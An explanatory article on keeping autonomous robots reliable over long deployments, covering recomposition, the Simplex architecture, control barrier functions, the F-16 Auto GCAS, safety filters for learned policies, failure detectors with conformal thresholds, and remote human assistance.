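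*Deployment Is Not Destiny*, from researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, goes further. It describes a system that lets a robot accept hardware and software it has never encountered before. A person still has to choose a new sensor, mount it on a rail and plug in a USB drive with its software. The robot then checks that the software suits its processor and fits in its memory, starts it in a container and adds the new abilities to its planning without a restart. The team used three real robots. One was a four-legged robot at a working nuclear reactor facility, where people changed its equipment twice during a mission, in 2 minutes 16 seconds and 3 minutes 19 seconds.

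The companion system makes that decision itself, but it can choose only among parts it already has descriptions of. *Lifelong Robot Recomposition via Persistent Categorical Modeling* (Swanbeck and Pryor, 2026) describes every piece of hardware, software and behaviour by what it requires and provides. For example, a thermal camera requires a place on the rail, a power supply and a driver program, and provides images in the dark. A solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy logical conditions, then looks for a combination of parts that meets every requirement and achieves the goal.

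If a working robot becomes unfit for its task, the solver can look for the new combination that changes the least:

cost of change = sum of the replacement costs of all parts added or removed

In a search-and-rescue demonstration, a four-legged robot had to assemble its equipment, locate people in an unmapped building and report on their condition. When it went more than ten metres from its human teammate, beyond radio range, it generated a new behaviour tree and walked back. When it entered a dark room, a check on the brightness of its images failed, and its solver proposed a thermal camera. The robot changed its own software, while the teammate swapped the cameras by following instructions in an augmented-reality headset. The robot's onboard computer took five to seven seconds to produce each solution.

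Swanbeck and Pryor report that an established planning program solved two of the same three problems in about one second. Their own system coped better with changes to the problem. In four smaller tests, such as a request to detect a kind of object that nobody had listed, it needed no changes to its model. The other planners often needed a person to rewrite 22 to 34 lines, or failed to find a correct or best solution. The system could also explain a failure. Given a $500 equipment budget, it took 0.08 seconds to identify the price of the $20,000 laser scanner as the obstacle.

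The demonstration was a single mission, so it is evidence that recomposition works on a real robot, but not that it helps one run for months. The descriptions of the parts are also a weak point. In the model, thermal and ordinary images were interchangeable for finding people. This worked, but the same assumption would fail for an object at room temperature. Swanbeck and colleagues want to combine the two systems. One difficulty is that the solver needs a finite list of parts, while the plug-in system is meant to accept anything.

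Rearrangement also creates more configurations to test. A robot with ten optional modules has 1,024 possible configurations, and testing each for a day would take almost three years. If engineers test only the common ones, the robot will be in an untested configuration when something unusual has happened.

### Failures that get through

Separate parts usually share something, and failures can spread through it. On the Mars rover Spirit, a file-system fault spread through the programs' shared working memory. A limit on each program's memory would have contained the fault, and such limits are much easier to include from the start than to add after a failure.

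TritonBot's record-keeping fault spread because one program depended on another that it did not need for giving tours. Containers do not prevent this. The STRANDS rule of assuming as little as possible about other components might have prevented it if the developers had applied the rule to every connection, including the unimportant ones.

The code that protects a robot can also stop it, as the program manager did on the inspection robot at the fusion reactor. According to NASA's study, this happens partly because engineers first design the normal functions in an oversimplified way and then add fault protection on top. The result is a brittle design with many patches and endless testing.

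The study therefore suggests making fault protection part of normal control. For example, a battery might have one program that regulates its temperature and another that switches off the charger if it gets too hot. Each estimates the battery's condition separately, so the two can work against each other. A single controller that estimates the temperature and handles the whole range from normal to dangerous would avoid this conflict. However, a fault in that controller would affect both regulation and protection, so integration reduces the fault containment that the study recommends elsewhere.

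The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle argued in *Complexity and Robustness* (2002) that even careful design can lead to such problems. In their view, systems that engineering or evolution has tuned to withstand common disturbances become "robust yet fragile". These systems cope very well with those disturbances but can fail badly when something rare happens or the design contains a small flaw. Much of the internal complexity of an aircraft or a cell provides this robustness, so complexity and fragility grow together.

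This example is a simplified version of a model Carlson and Doyle used, of a forest with firebreaks. Suppose 99 per cent of sparks land in the western half of the forest, the forester has enough firebreaks to divide the forest into 11 plots, and each spark burns down one plot. With equal plots, every fire destroys about 9 per cent of the forest. If the forester instead divides the west into ten equal plots and leaves the east as one, a fire in the west destroys 5 per cent and a fire in the east destroys 50 per cent. The average loss falls to about 5.5 per cent, so the second design is better as long as the sparks keep landing mostly in the west. If the climate changes and they start landing in the east, each fire destroys more than five times as much forest as it would with equal plots.

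A robot that works for years is likely to experience some change of this kind. For example, Mars Global Surveyor's fault protection was designed to handle overcharged batteries but not batteries heated by the Sun. Protection can still be worthwhile, since the forester's firebreaks reduce losses in most years. Engineers cannot use the argument to predict which rare event will occur, but it gives them a reason to keep some means of recovery that depends on as little of the system as possible, such as the hardware command that rescued Spirit.

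## Can a simple safety system guard a complex controller?

A safety system can be much simpler than the controller it guards, because it only has to prevent harm, not do the robot's job. A hospital robot's main controller has to find a way through crowded corridors, share lifts and deliver blood samples. Its safety system might only have to stop the robot before it hits somebody. If engineers can verify the safety system thoroughly, they may not need to verify the main controller to the same standard. The computer scientist Lui Sha calls this principle "using simplicity to control complexity".

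### A fast program and a reliable one

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting problem. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove this for a faster, more complicated one. They can still use the fast program if they add a small, verified checker. The checker lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, then goes through the list once to check its order. If the fast program takes too long or leaves the list unsorted, the slow program sorts it instead.

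The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that this would hold even if a human did the fast sorting. A University of Illinois lecture based on Sha's slides presents the problem as an exam. A student, Joe, has a 50 per cent chance of getting the fast program right. A fast, correct answer earns an A, a slow, correct one a B and an incorrect one an F. Joe fails half the time with the fast program alone, but gets an A or a B with the slow program as a backup.

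Robots are harder to guard than sorting programs, because a simple program can check whether a list is sorted but not whether turning left is the best way through a crowd. However, the guard only has to calculate whether a simple, well-verified fallback controller could still keep the robot safe after it carries out the command. If it could, the guard lets the command through; otherwise, the fallback controller takes over.

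Sha named this arrangement the Simplex architecture. It consists of a complex controller, a fallback controller and a rule for switching between them. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's summary of Sha's original 2001 paper, says the complex controller may include parts that are difficult to verify, such as neural networks. The fallback gives up performance for stability and runs on a minimal operating system. The guarantee holds only if faults in the complex software cannot corrupt or delay the fallback. The Mars rover Spirit would not have met this condition, because its programs shared their working memory.

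Boeing built something similar into the 777 airliner. Its flight software has two sets of control laws, the rules that turn the pilot's inputs into movements of the wing and tail surfaces. The normal set is sophisticated and specific to the 777. The secondary set derives from the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Sha requires the normal laws to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary laws can handle.

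The 747's control laws count as simple under NASA's definition of complexity because engineers understand them well. Many robots have no control laws that are understood as well. For example, nobody has 25 years of experience with any method of controlling a humanoid.

### Why not build several versions?

Engineers could also have several teams write the same controller independently and let the versions vote. Sha's 2001 model suggests that this can waste effort. It gives the probability that software runs without failure for a time t as

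R = exp(−k × C × t ÷ E)

Here C is the software's complexity, E is the development effort, and k is a constant. Reliability falls with complexity and rises with effort, so a team that divides its budget among three versions makes each less reliable.

Suppose a single version, built with the whole budget, fails once in ten years on average. The model then gives these results for different ways of spending the same budget:

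| What the team builds | Chance of a year without failure |
|---|---|
| One version | 90.5% |
| Three versions that vote | 83.3% |
| Two equally complex versions and a perfect check | 96.7% |
| One complex version, a backup a tenth as complex and a perfect check | 99.6% |

In the last two rows, each version gets half the budget, and the check uses none of it. Voting does worse than a single version. Much of the improvement in the other rows comes from the check, which detects a failure and switches to the backup. Making the backup simple then cuts the remaining risk by a factor of nine.

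The calculation assumes a perfect check, which Sha acknowledged is not easy to achieve in practice. If the check missed one failure in ten, the last figure would drop to 97.9 per cent, making failure about six times as likely. Sha chose the formula to match some general observations about software, such as that the last few bugs are the hardest to find, rather than to fit measured failure rates.

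Strigini (2007) writes in *Achieving effective diversity between redundant software-based components* that all the empirical evidence shows some gain in reliability or safety from diverse versions. This doesn't directly contradict Sha, because several versions can be better than several copies of one program and still be a poor use of a fixed budget. But the evidence is a good reason not to treat the 83.3 per cent as a prediction.

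### When the fallback has to take over

The fallback must take over while it can still prevent an accident. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

Suppose a hospital robot drives at 1.5 metres a second, can brake at 1 metre per second squared and needs 0.2 seconds before the brakes take effect. The distance it needs is

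stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)
= 1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5² ÷ 2
= 0.3 + 1.125 = 1.425 metres

The fallback, which here just brakes, must therefore take over before the gap to an obstacle shrinks below about 1.43 metres. If the guard measures the gap ten times a second, the robot can travel 15 centimetres between measurements, so the guard should switch to the fallback at about 1.58 metres. At half the speed, the robot can stop in 0.43 metres, less than a third of the distance.

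For most robots, the guard has to track more than one speed and one distance. For a machine that has to balance, engineers can calculate a region of positions and speeds from which the fallback will always return it to a stable state. Sha's method finds the largest ellipsoid-shaped region of this kind that fits within the machine's physical limits. The guard switches to the fallback when the machine reaches the edge of this region.

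For complicated machines, engineers may be unable to calculate the region in advance. The guard can instead simulate the fallback from the robot's current state, many times a second, and switch to it when the simulated recovery is only just safe. Hobbs and colleagues note that this works better in changing surroundings, but the predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

The rule also has to specify when the main controller gets control back. If this happens as soon as the robot is safe again, the two controllers may alternate rapidly. A robot following a slow-moving bed might brake, speed up and brake again all the way down a corridor. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this rapid switching can wear out motors and brakes, which matters more over a year than in a demonstration. Engineers can avoid it by having the fallback keep control for a set time or until a person resets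 the robot, although a robot meant to work alone should rarely need a person to reset it.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A control barrier function lets a guard adjust commands gradually instead of switching controllers. It is a quantity, h, that is zero or positive as long as the robot is in a safe state. The guard limits how quickly h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one. Among the commands that satisfy this rule, the guard picks the one closest to what the main controller wanted:

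minimise ‖u − u_wanted‖²
subject to dh/dt ≥ −α × h

(Notomista's rule for robots like SlothBot is the special case in which u_wanted is zero.)

For the hospital robot, h can be the gap to the obstacle minus the stopping distance:

h = d − 0.2v − v² ÷ 2

The gap d is in metres, v is the speed, and the command u is the acceleration. As the robot approaches a stationary obstacle, d shrinks by v metres every second, so dh/dt = −v − (0.2 + v) × u. Putting this into the rule gives a limit on the acceleration:

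u ≤ (αh − v) ÷ (0.2 + v)

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 1.5 metres a second, the guard does nothing to a robot that is four metres away and wants to keep its speed. It would even let the robot accelerate at up to 0.63 metres per second squared. At 2.93 metres the limit reaches zero, so the robot may no longer speed up. If the robot were still going at 1.5 metres a second with two metres left, the guard would make it brake at 0.54 metres per second squared, and at 1.43 metres it would require 0.88. In practice the robot would be slower by then, because the guard would have started braking earlier. (A strict proof would have to model the 0.2-second delay itself instead of treating it as extra distance.)

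The value of α determines how cautious the guard is. With α = 5, the guard would start slowing the robot only when the gap had shrunk to 1.73 metres, so the robot would spend more time at full speed but brake harder.

The safety condition can involve something other than distance, such as battery charge. In one of Notomista's experiments, seven small robots with barrier functions for battery charge spread out to watch over an area. The guard sent robots to a charger when necessary, so their measured charge stayed within the set limits throughout. In a related simulation, the robot had to spend more time away from its planned path to recharge.

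### Fighter jets that pull themselves up

The strongest evidence from real use comes from the F-16 fighter jet. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) guards against failures of the pilot, a controller that nobody can verify. Pilots can pass out in a tight turn or lose track of which way is up. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began now. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a NASA briefing by Skoog, divides this path into a short delay, a roll to level wings with a hard pull upwards, and a climb. If the path, with a safety margin, would touch the ground on a stored terrain map, the system takes control and flies the recovery.

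In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while an instructor shouted over the radio. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

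In *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The head of the company's Israeli division gave the same totals as minimums when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Navy also plans to install it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, Aviation Week reported in September 2026. The totals do not include crashes the system failed to prevent. According to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98 per cent of such fatal crashes, but AFRL is the US Air Force laboratory that helped develop it.

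Auto GCAS succeeded partly because it rarely interferes. Six earlier warning systems on the F-16 had not changed the accident rate per flight hour, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The warnings were useless to an unconscious pilot, and they often came so early that other pilots ignored them or switched them off. Auto GCAS's developers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way.

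To find out when an automatic recovery would be too early, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They decided that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. In *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, Altunkaya and Özkol (2025) argue that research has still paid too little attention to this problem. They adjust a barrier function to the flight conditions so that it intervenes only when necessary.

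Guarding a robot is harder than guarding the jet in one respect. A hospital robot has to detect people who were not in the corridor a second earlier, whereas the jet carries a map of the ground, which doesn't move.

### Filters around learned policies

Researchers now place similar guards, usually called safety filters, between vision-language-action models and the robots' motors. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes earlier examples. Hu and colleagues corrected a model's movements as it ran to avoid collisions, and Brunke and colleagues added constraints based on meaning, which would include keeping water away from a laptop. Other filters account for the robot's whole body, as in *VLPSA* (2026), or for moving hazards, as in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026). Both matter in a kitchen, where a filter that checked only the gripper might let the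 elbow hit someone walking past.

These filters suit learned policies because they don't depend on how the policy works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a filter gets no harder to verify as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not verify it again when they change the controller. A company could therefore retrain a policy every month without proving again that the robot will stop in time. But a filter covers only the harms it was built for, and Hobbs and colleagues stress that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

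A filter can also make the policy perform worse. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes a filter in which h is based on the distance between the perceived obstacle and an ellipsoid around the robot's body. Each correction can take the robot away from the situations in its training demonstrations, so the safety system itself can cause a distribution shift. Suppose a policy has learned to reach straight for a cup, and the filter pushes the arm around a vase. The arm is now in a position that the demonstrations didn't include, so the next command may be poor and could require another correction. The models that Wang and colleagues tested had similar trouble when the arm started from a different pose.

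*Intervention-Robust VLA* addresses this by collecting more varied demonstrations, so that the policy's training covers more of the states a filter might push it into. This probably helps, but it weakens the idea that engineers can design the controller and its guard separately. The guard can keep the robot safe with any policy, but the robot will do its job well only if the policy can handle the guard's interventions.

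### Faulty sensors and worn brakes

A guard usually relies on the same sensors as the controller. If the hospital robot's laser scanner reports every obstacle as ten centimetres further away than it is, the robot will start braking ten centimetres too late and hit the obstacle at about 0.45 metres a second. A larger safety margin would prevent this, but it would not help with a glass door that the laser shines straight through, because neither the controller nor the guard would detect the door. Engineers can give the guard its own sensor, such as an ultrasonic one, but this adds another part that can fail.

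Auto GCAS checks its inputs for missing signals and implausible values, because a faulty navigation sensor could make it roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. If it can't verify the aircraft's orientation, it switches itself off, according to the FAA VAIL Project's *gcas introduction*. That makes sense with a pilot on board who is usually able to take over. An unattended robot has no such backup, so it would have to stop instead.

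Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, applied this idea to a laboratory's model cars, which had been colliding. Cameras tracked the cars, and new software estimated each car's location and the uncertainty of that estimate. If the uncertainty was too high, the car stopped. In trials, the software identified and located the cars correctly at least 99 per cent of the time. Estimating uncertainty is much harder when a neural network does the perceiving, and learned failure detectors are meant to solve this problem.

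The guard's calculations also assume that the robot behaves as it did when it was new. If worn brakes slow it at only 0.8 metres per second squared instead of 1, and the fallback still takes over at 1.43 metres, the robot will hit the obstacle at 0.67 metres per second. The proof that the robot stops in time is still mathematically correct and the software hasn't changed, but the proof assumes stronger brakes than the robot now has. Engineers can allow for some wear from the start, and they should measure the stopping distance regularly during a long deployment.

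### Harms that are hard to write as a formula

Many harms are harder to put into a formula than a gap in metres. Whether a robot spills hot soup depends on how full the bowl is, how thick the soup is, and how the arm tilts and accelerates. Engineers could limit the tilt to five degrees and the acceleration to a low value whenever the robot holds a bowl. But the guard would then have to recognise bowls, and the limits would slow the robot even when the bowl was empty.

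Researchers have tried to learn the barrier function from data instead. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tested this on a robot arm handling a bag that could spill. A neural network predicted how the scene would change, and a learned function rated how close the scene was to a spill. Without a filter, the arm always lifted the bag and spilled its contents. With a filter that switched to a fallback, the arm lifted the bag the least but could hardly move it along the table. The learned barrier function is meant to avoid this because it can vary how much it corrects the arm's movements.

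*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) presents a safety filter that accepts its constraint in words. In tests, it treated a forbidden object differently from a harmless one, so it was not just avoiding everything. When the task was to stack blocks in a specified order, the filter usually guided the arm to the right block, but the arm completed the stack much less often. Many of these failures happened after the filter had guided the arm correctly.

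These filters cover harms that engineers could not otherwise guard against, but much of Sha's argument doesn't apply to them. A learned filter is another neural network, subject to distribution shift, and engineers can't verify it the way they can verify a stopping distance. It would be sensible to add one to a simple guard rather than replace the guard, so that if the filter makes a mistake about soup, the guard can still prevent a collision.

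### When stopping is not safe

Simplex needs a fallback that puts the machine in a safe state. A wheeled robot can simply stop and stay put, but where it stops matters, since a delivery robot in a lift doorway may block a patient's bed. For vehicles that cannot stop, Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of an aeroplane circling at a safe height and a spacecraft staying in an orbit that avoids other spacecraft.

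A walking robot has no equally simple option. Mid-step, its weight may be well in front of the foot on the ground, and it has to put the other foot down to avoid falling. If a humanoid with its centre of mass one metre up locked its joints while leaning two degrees past its balance point, one second later it would be leaning about 23 degrees. Cutting the power would also make it fall, possibly onto a person the guard was meant to protect.

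The fallback for a humanoid therefore has to keep balancing, perhaps while taking a few more steps and putting down whatever the robot is carrying. This is itself a difficult control problem. In Figure's Helix 02, a neural network keeps the robot balanced. If the fallback uses that network, it depends on something nobody has verified. Otherwise, engineers have to develop a second way of balancing and prove that it can take over from any position the network gets the robot into.

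*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) proposes replacing the advance proof that the fallback is safe with checks made while the system runs, so engineers could use a neural network as the fallback. The checks would still have to predict what happens when a heavy robot steps on a wet floor or bumps into a chair. For now, the most reliable way to protect people from a humanoid may be to keep them at a distance, which limits where the robot can work.

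### What caution costs over months

A guard that assumes worst-case conditions slows the robot down every day. Suppose the hospital robot can see only one metre ahead in its busiest corridors. If its guard assumes braking of 1 metre per second squared, the robot can drive at up to 1.23 metres a second and stop in time. If the engineers assume half that braking to allow for wet floors, the limit falls to 0.90 metres a second. For a robot that drives five kilometres a day in such corridors, the cautious assumption adds about 24 minutes of travel a day, or 12 hours a month. A guard that could detect wet floors would save most of that time but would be more complicated and harder to verify.

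False alarms also add up. A guard that checks for danger ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million raises a false alarm, the robot will stop unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of operation. This is a minor nuisance if the robot resumes by itself, but if someone has to reset it each time, continuous operation would require about 26 resets a month. To reduce that to one a month, the guard could raise only one false alarm in about 26 million checks.

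Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the guard less sensitive, but it will then miss more real dangers. The right balance depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, which should reopen even if there is only a small chance that someone is in the way, because an unnecessary reopening does little harm. Unnecessary stops are probably more acceptable in a robot that carries laboratory samples than in one that carries people. But staff who have to restart a robot every day have a strong incentive to disable its guard, as F-16 pilots did with the early warning systems.

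## Can a robot tell that it is failing, and get help?

A safety guard that stops a hospital robot from hitting people does not help if the robot drops a blood sample and drives on with an empty drawer, so the robot needs another way to detect that its task is going wrong. Straube and colleagues treat this as a matter of competence, in which an autonomous robot has to judge in each situation whether it can cope alone or needs help from a person or another machine. They write that "no general formula is known" for this judgement. It depends on the abilities the situation demands, the abilities the robot has, the actions available to it and any legal or ethical limits, each of which is a research field.

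For now, qualified people usually decide beforehand what a robot may do alone. Straube and colleagues describe robots that explored lava caves on Tenerife as practice for the Moon and Mars. The robots mapped the caves and simulated each step before taking it, but they could not reason about a blocked way back or a faulty sensor. Engineers can also build robots, such as robot vacuum cleaners, that do so little, and with so little force, that a misjudgement hardly matters.

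Researchers have made more progress on a narrower problem, which is detecting that a robot is failing at a particular task.

### Where the warning signs come from

A failure detector is a run-time monitor that calculates a score while the robot works and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The score can come from inside the policy's own network. Before a vision-language-action model outputs a movement, its last layer produces a long list of numbers. *SAFE* (2025) reports that during failed runs these numbers tend to fall in the same region, even when the tasks are different. Its detector is a very small network trained on successful and failed runs to turn these numbers into a score. Computing the score takes less than a millisecond, under 1 per cent of the time the policy needs.

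Failed runs are hard to collect, and a robot can fail in more ways than anyone can list. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, therefore trained detectors on successful runs only. Their best detector measures how much the current camera images and joint positions differ from those in successful runs. This approach can mistake an unfamiliar situation for a failure, which is especially a problem for a robot that is supposed to take on new tasks.

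A detector can also compare the policy's consecutive plans, which overlap because policies usually plan again before finishing the previous sequence of movements. If the overlapping parts differ greatly, the robot is probably behaving erratically. In its original form, this method draws 256 possible plans at every step, which took 1.45 seconds per step in Xu and colleagues' tests, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for their own score.

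Measuring disagreement does not detect when a robot keeps repeating a useless movement. A thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), therefore adds a vision-language model, a network that can answer questions about images, to check whether the task is making progress. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals that need less computation. One works well when the robot moves jerkily, and the other when it keeps retrying the same action. Only the combination was reliable across tasks.

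### How well the detectors work

*SAFE* compares many kinds of score in four sets of simulated tests. The table gives the chance that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

| Source of the score | Tasks used in training (%) | New tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities the policy assigns to its own outputs | 55.8 | 61.6 |
| Disagreement between consecutive plans (fast version) | 74.2 | 73.7 |
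| Xu and colleagues' score, adapted | 79.7 | 71.0 |
| *SAFE* | 81.4 | 78.0 |

The first row covers only two of the four sets and the second covers three, so the comparison is not exact. Even so, a policy's confidence in its own outputs was clearly a poor guide to whether it was failing. Of the two best detectors, *SAFE* lost less performance on new tasks, which matters for a robot that will meet new tasks for years. One version of *SAFE* also did best in a test on a real Franka arm. The test used 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each, and three of the tasks were kept out of training.

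Xu and colleagues tested a failure detector on a two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. Its balanced accuracy was about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that the detector catches and the share of successes that it lets pass without an alarm. These figures average the best score in each setting, so an engineer who had to choose one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

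When failures are rare, a detector with a balanced accuracy of 74 per cent can raise mostly false alarms. If a policy succeeds in 950 of 1,000 attempts, a detector that correctly classifies 74 per cent of both failures and successes will catch 37 of the 50 failures but also raise 247 false alarms. Only about one alarm in eight will be real.

The warnings also tend to come late. Xu and colleagues' alarms came, on average, before a successful run would have finished, but in their examples the score jumped just as the gripper lost its hold. On the real arm, *SAFE* raised alarms after the robot had frozen or an object had slipped, though in simulation some alarms may have come before human reviewers thought the run had failed. An alarm raised when a glass vial slips comes too late to save the vial, but it can stop the robot from driving off without it.

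*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tries to gain time by predicting the outcome of a proposed action before the robot carries it out. *FailureSpot* (2026) trains its detector to identify when a failure begins, not just whether the run fails. Average detection times need careful interpretation because, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out, a detector that raises an alarm at the start of every run is useless but has an excellent detection time.

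### Setting the threshold from past successes

Engineers could choose the alarm threshold by trial and error, but most of these detectors use conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits how often a successful run causes a false alarm. In its simplest form, with a limit of 10 per cent, it works like this:

1. Collect 99 successful runs that played no part in training the detector.
2. Note the highest score in each run.
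3. Sort these 99 scores and use the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. Raise an alarm if the score in a new run ever exceeds the threshold.

If the new run is also a success under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten places, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10 per cent. For n runs and a limit of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

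k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes this constant threshold as simple but conservative. *SAFE* and Xu and colleagues vary the threshold during the task, setting it at each moment to the average score of successful runs plus a margin. A score that is normal while the gripper closes on an object might be alarming while the arm moves through empty space.

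The method needs no assumptions about the shape of the scores' distribution, and it limits false alarms over a whole run rather than at each check. But it guarantees nothing about missed failures, because even a detector that never raised an alarm would meet the limit on false alarms.

A robot that does 200 tasks a day with a 10 per cent limit on false alarms could raise about 20 of them a day. To lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, engineers would need at least 999 successful runs, because with fewer the threshold would have to be higher than any score they have recorded. Some researchers leave out the "+ 1" in the formula, which makes the limit approximate, as *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) acknowledges about its own threshold. With 20 runs and a nominal limit of 10 per cent, leaving it out can raise the expected false-alarm rate to about 14 per cent.

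The 10 per cent is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineers might have collected. With the one set they have, the true rate could easily be 7 or 13 per cent, and that rate will stay the same for as long as the robot uses the threshold.

### When conditions drift

The ranking argument works only if new runs resemble the old ones, and over a long deployment they gradually stop doing so. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift, changed surroundings and changes in operator behavior as reasons the guarantee may not hold in use. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the guarantee can also lapse when the control policy changes, because the new policy may produce different scores. A company that retrains its policy every month may therefore need a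 new set of successful runs every month.

Xu and colleagues set thresholds for failure detectors under ordinary conditions, then gave the real robot either a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it or a green towel instead of the white and grey ones in its training data. Most of the detectors did worse, and at times they flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. These false alarms were partly reasonable, since many of the successful runs were slow and jerky. In simulation, however, the ordinary thresholds still worked well after the camera was raised by ten centimetres.

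Setting thresholds from successful runs under the new conditions reduced the problem, but someone has to collect those runs and confirm that they succeeded. *SAFECAST* (2026) prepares for change by training the detector and setting its threshold on deliberately altered cases, which made detection more robust. This can cover only the kinds of change developers anticipate.

Regular recalibration can hide gradual wear. If a gripper weakens slightly every week and engineers reset the threshold every month from recent successes, the weaker grip comes to count as normal. Engineers could guard against this by keeping the robot's original runs and checking how far the scores have moved since then.

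### Why most alarms can be false

Failures are rare compared with the number of checks, so even a very accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector checks a robot once a second and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of checks. A day has 86,400 seconds, so it will raise about 86 false alarms a day. If the robot has one real failure a day and the detector catches it, then

share of alarms that are real = 1 ÷ (1 + 86.4) = 1.1 per cent

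The false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in 86,400 checks for half of the alarms to be real. Until it does, anyone who responds to the alarms will soon learn to ignore them.

Checking less often, at more informative moments, greatly reduces false alarms. If the robot grasps 500 objects a day and the detector checks only whether each grasp worked, the same 0.1 per cent rate gives one false alarm every two days, and two thirds of all alarms are real. But the robot may carry on for a while after a failure that happens between checks.

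Engineers can also have the robot ignore alarms that don't last. A shadow that causes one false alarm will probably still be there a second later, so two in a row will happen more often than the once every 12 days or so expected if the checks were independent. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* smooths its scores over the last 50 readings, which removes brief spikes but adds a small delay.

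A second, slower detector can check each alarm before anyone responds. If it dismisses 95 per cent of the false alarms and confirms 90 per cent of the real ones, about four false alarms a day remain, and the share of alarms that are real rises from 1 to 17 per cent. This works only if the two detectors make different mistakes, so a vision-language model that looks at the whole scene is probably a better choice than another detector that reads the same network.

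Finally, the first response to an alarm can be brief. If the robot pauses for two seconds and looks again, 86 false alarms a day take up less than three minutes.

### Retry, retreat, stop or call

The robot's next step should depend on what the failure has changed. If the gripper closed without catching anything, nothing has moved, so the robot can try again. If the arm has ended up in an odd position, it is better to return to the starting pose before trying again, since learned policies handle unfamiliar poses badly. If a vial has broken on the floor, any further movement could spread the contents, so the robot should stop or switch to a fallback controller.

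Retrying can greatly reduce calls for help. If each retry fixes 60 per cent of the remaining failures and the robot retries twice before calling, 16 per cent of failures reach a person. The share is higher if the cause persists, as it probably did for the STRANDS robots on carpet. A limit on retries prevents a stuck robot from continuing until its battery is empty.

### How many robots one person can help

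If each robot needs two minutes of help an hour, one person can serve at most 30 robots, since 30 × 2 minutes fills the hour. The person would have no time for breaks, and the calls would have to arrive one after another, whereas real calls overlap. The table uses a standard queueing model in which each robot works for an hour on average before it needs help, calls arrive at random and take two minutes on average, and a robot stands still until its call is over.

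| Robots per person | Average wait before help begins | Robots standing still at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46 seconds | 0.4 |
| 20 | 2.5 minutes | 1.4 |
| 30 | 7.2 minutes | 4.0 |

How long a robot can acceptably wait for help depends on where it is. Seven minutes may not matter in a storeroom, but even one minute is too long in a lift doorway.

False alarms also take up the helper's time. If all 86 daily false alarms from each robot reached the helper and each took a minute to dismiss, they would add 3.6 minutes of work an hour per robot, and the maximum number of robots one person could help would fall from 30 to ten. A better failure detector could therefore save more staff time than a better policy.

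### What companies disclose about remote help

Driverless cars and trucks also call people for help. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often this happens, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). At nearly all of these companies, remote staff can only advise the vehicle, but Tesla's can also drive it at up to ten miles an hour.

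Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43. The agents answer requests from the cars but do not monitor them. Only agents in a special response team in the United States can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

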